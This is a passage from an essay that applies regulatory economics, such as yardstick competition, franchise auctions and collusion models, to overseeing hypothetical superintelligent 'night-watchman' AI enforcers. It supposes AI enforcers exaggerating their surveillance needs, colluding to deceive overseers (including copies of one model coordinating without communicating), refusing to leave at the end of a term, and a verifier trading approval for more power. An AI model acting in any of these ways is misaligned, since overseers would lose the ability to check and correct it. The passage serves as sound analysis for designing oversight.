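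Williamson thought auctions could work for trucking, local airlines and perhaps postal delivery. The government can own the terminals and post offices, and a company that loses can sell its trucks or planes. The founders could similarly own the enforcer's satellites, sensors and data centres, and lend them to whichever system holds the job. Experience is harder to hand over. An understudy could study the incumbent's records, but if a threat is exaggerated in those records, it might learn to exaggerate the threat too.

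If developers competed by promising to use the fewest powers, Oakland's experience suggests that the winner would make up for it wherever the contract was vague, which could include the night watchman's duty to stop extortion. Neeman and Orosel also worry that companies will promise excellent service and then provide poor service, and they would sell the licence to whoever pays most. This would be a bad way to choose an enforcer, because the highest bidder might be the developer that expected to gain most from controlling it. Reputation would also help less, because a cable company that cheated one city could lose bids in others, while the developer of an enforcer for the whole world would have nowhere else to bid.

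A fixed term makes an enforcer's refusal to leave as obvious as a cancelled election, so governments would know when to resist. It doesn't force the enforcer out, though, so governments would still need one that agreed to leave or that they could overpower.

### Setting one region's powers by the others' needs

Yardstick competition regulates each local monopoly by comparing it with similar ones elsewhere. Shleifer (1985), in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, proposes making each company's price depend on the costs of identical companies, so that each gains by cutting its own costs to the efficient level. Shleifer compares this to how Medicare, the American health insurance programme, pays hospitals according to the patient's diagnosis.

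Suppose three enforcers each protect a region with the same number of districts. Overseers measure how much surveillance access each one uses, and set its allowance for the next period at the average of the other two:

allowance for region A = (use in region B + use in region C) / 2.

| Region | Access used per district | Allowance | Allowance if A's use rises to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 7 | 7 |
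| B | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| C | 6 | 9 | 10 |

Region A's enforcer can't raise its own allowance by using more access or exaggerating its needs. Doing so would only raise the other two enforcers' allowances. If the overseers included A in the average, all three would receive 8 units, and A could gain two thirds of a unit by raising its use from 10 to 12.

Region A may need 10 units, perhaps because it has more laboratories, and an allowance of 7 would then leave people unprotected. Shleifer's method also works when companies differ in ways the regulator can observe, so the overseers could set an allowance per laboratory instead of per district. This wouldn't help if only the enforcer knew about the difference, such as the presence of an unusually skilful terrorist group. Region C's enforcer uses 6 units but receives 9, so its reward for using less is spare surveillance access.

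Dijkstra, Haan and Mulder (2015), in *Design of Yardstick Competition and Consumer Prices*, list cases where regulators have used this method, including for water companies and electricity networks in Britain and energy grids in the Netherlands and Spain. Efficiency improved or prices fell in several cases, but others were less successful. The comparison also has to affect what a company receives. Illinois's commission could see what neighbouring plants paid for coal, yet one company overpaid for years.

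The choice of formula matters too. Dijkstra and colleagues ran a laboratory experiment in which participants acted as managers and repeatedly chose their company's costs. Prices were lowest overall when each company's price depended only on the others' costs. They were highest when every company's price equaled the lowest cost among them. Under that rule, the company with the lowest cost gains nothing by saving another dollar, because its own price also falls by a dollar. The companies can therefore all keep their costs high, and none has a reason to cut its own.

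### Splitting the enforcer

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* suggests several ways to divide the work. In one, separate systems protect people from biological threats, prevent the use of unsafe AI, and negotiate between countries to prevent war. Each would need less power than a single enforcer, and a fault in one might leave the others working. But each would be the only supplier of its kind of protection. If someone used an AI system to design a virus, two enforcers might both claim the case, or each might leave it to the other. The enforcer that prevents the use of unsafe AI could also decide which upgrades the others could have.

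In another variant, a Chinese night watchman oversees the United States and its allies, and an American one oversees the rest of the world. Like rival auditors, each sponsor would look hard for faults in the other's system. Neyman leaves open what happens if the American system tries to stop China from invading Taiwan and the Chinese system tries to stop the American one from intervening.

In the third variant, one system decides, a second verifies the decision and a third acts on it. The verifier can block a forbidden action, but it can't correct the first system's failure to notice an attack. It will also sometimes block an action people need. If it wrongly rejects 2 of every 100 justified actions and the third system fails to carry out 1 more, 3 attacks will go ahead that a perfect enforcer would have stopped. The third system holds all the force, so the arrangement restrains that system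 only if it waits for permission.

Dividing the work by region could also let enforcers test different policies at the same time. Rost notes that theories of polycentric government, in which many centres share authority, value diversity, redundancy and the chance to experiment. If one region's enforcer closed suspect laboratories for 30 days and another's only sent inspectors, people could compare the results. A single enforcer would have to try one policy after the other while the threats changed.

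### Shared faults

All these devices lose much of their value if the systems are copies of one model. Suppose the enforcers in all three regions overestimate danger and use 9 units of access where 6 would be enough. Each region's allowance will then be 9, and none will look unusual. An understudy trained the same way would also use 9, and a verifier from the same family would approve the request.

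Using enforcers from different developers should reduce shared mistakes, though less so if the models are very accurate, because such models tend to share them. Giving the enforcers different mandates might also help, because a system trained to negotiate treaties may not make the same errors as one trained to watch laboratories. But overseers couldn't then judge one by comparing it with the other. For a useful comparison, they need enforcers that do the same job and have as little else in common as possible.

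### Collusion between enforcers

Suppliers that a regulator compares can also agree to deceive it. *Yardstick competition, franchise bidding and collusive incentives* (Chong and Huet, 2006) models two local monopolies with the same underlying costs, which only the companies know. Suppose two enforcers each need 6 units of access per district and, as in the earlier example, can either admit this or claim 10. If both claim 10, each gets 400 more units than it needs. If only one does, the overseers conclude that it is lying and can penalise it and reward the other.

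In a single round, a reward of slightly more than 400 is enough to make an enforcer break the agreement. But enforcers would meet the same overseers every year. Suppose 6 units are always enough, each enforcer values next year's spare access at 90 per cent of this year's, and one betrayal ends the agreement for good. Cooperation is then worth 400 / (1 − 0.9) = 4,000 units to each enforcer, so the reward has to be larger than that. If both enforcers really need 10 units, though, a reward that large could lead one to claim it needs 6, run 400 units short and collect the reward, while the overseers penalised the honest one.

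Chong and Huet doubt that regulators can always pay such high rewards, and ask whether auctions would help. If the winner keeps its franchise for long enough and companies are moderately patient, an auction makes collusion harder to sustain, because each company is tempted to bid for both markets. Very impatient companies may find it easier to collude with an auction. For enforcers, an auction could defeat its own purpose, because a system that won both regions would leave the overseers with nothing to compare it with.

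Copies of one model might not need to communicate to collude. Each could infer from its own choice to claim 10 that the others would do the same. Systems from different developers, with different costs and aims, should find it harder to settle on the same false claim. Economists generally expect collusion to be easier among a few similar companies, and Dijkstra and colleagues found in an earlier experiment that companies of different sizes colluded less. Neither is about AI systems, which might be much better than people at working out an agreement.

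The other devices can fail in the same way. A verifier could approve the deciding system's excesses in return for a wider mandate of its own, and the American and Chinese systems could overlook intrusions that give them both more power. So auditors should also look for suspicious agreement, such as two enforcers whose claims always rise together even though the threats in their regions differ.

### Rivals that fight

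Preventing collusion makes the enforcers more like rivals, who may fight. The founders could allow the American and Chinese night watchmen to act only when both agree, but then neither would stop an invasion that either sponsor supported. If either could act alone, everyone would live under whichever system was more suspicious. A court could settle disputes, as in Nozick's story, but only while the two stay evenly matched. If one system received an upgrade that would let it win quickly, it would have less reason to obey a ruling against it, so the founders would have to upgrade both at the same time.

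Regional enforcers would be less likely to fight if each had only enough force for its own region, although a virus that escaped from one region could still start a dispute. With fixed terms, the danger is greatest at the handover, when the outgoing enforcer and its successor might both be running. If separate systems decide, verify and act, only the one that acts is armed, which prevents a fight between armed systems but also leaves the other two unable to stop it.

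### What the devices leave missing

Each device does part of what departing customers do in an ordinary market.

| Device | Reveals bad performance | Punishes it | Provides a replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed term with an understudy | Not by itself; voters rely on audits | Yes, if the enforcer or its developer wants to keep the job | Yes, if the incumbent hands over power |
| Comparison between regions | Yes, unless all regions share the fault | Partly; a wasteful enforcer gets less than it uses | No |
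| Separate systems for separate threats | Very little | No | No |
| American and Chinese enforcers | Yes, when the fault harms the other sponsor | Possibly, at the risk of war | Possibly, but only one enforcer would remain |
| Separate systems to decide, verify and act | Yes, for proposals outside the mandate | No; it only blocks them | No |

Comparison and fixed terms complement each other best. Comparing three regions could show voters which enforcer to remove, and a neighbouring region's system could take over temporarily. But if that system ran both regions for long, it might become as hard to remove as any other incumbent.

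People in a badly run region still couldn't leave without moving to another part of the world, and most couldn't afford to. The founders could instead offer real exit by letting whole countries change enforcer at the end of each term, but countries would move to the stronger protector, as Nozick's clients did, until only one enforcer mattered. The founders could prevent this by limiting how many countries each enforcer may protect. A popular enforcer would then have to turn some countries away, and their people would remain under the enforcer they had tried to leave.
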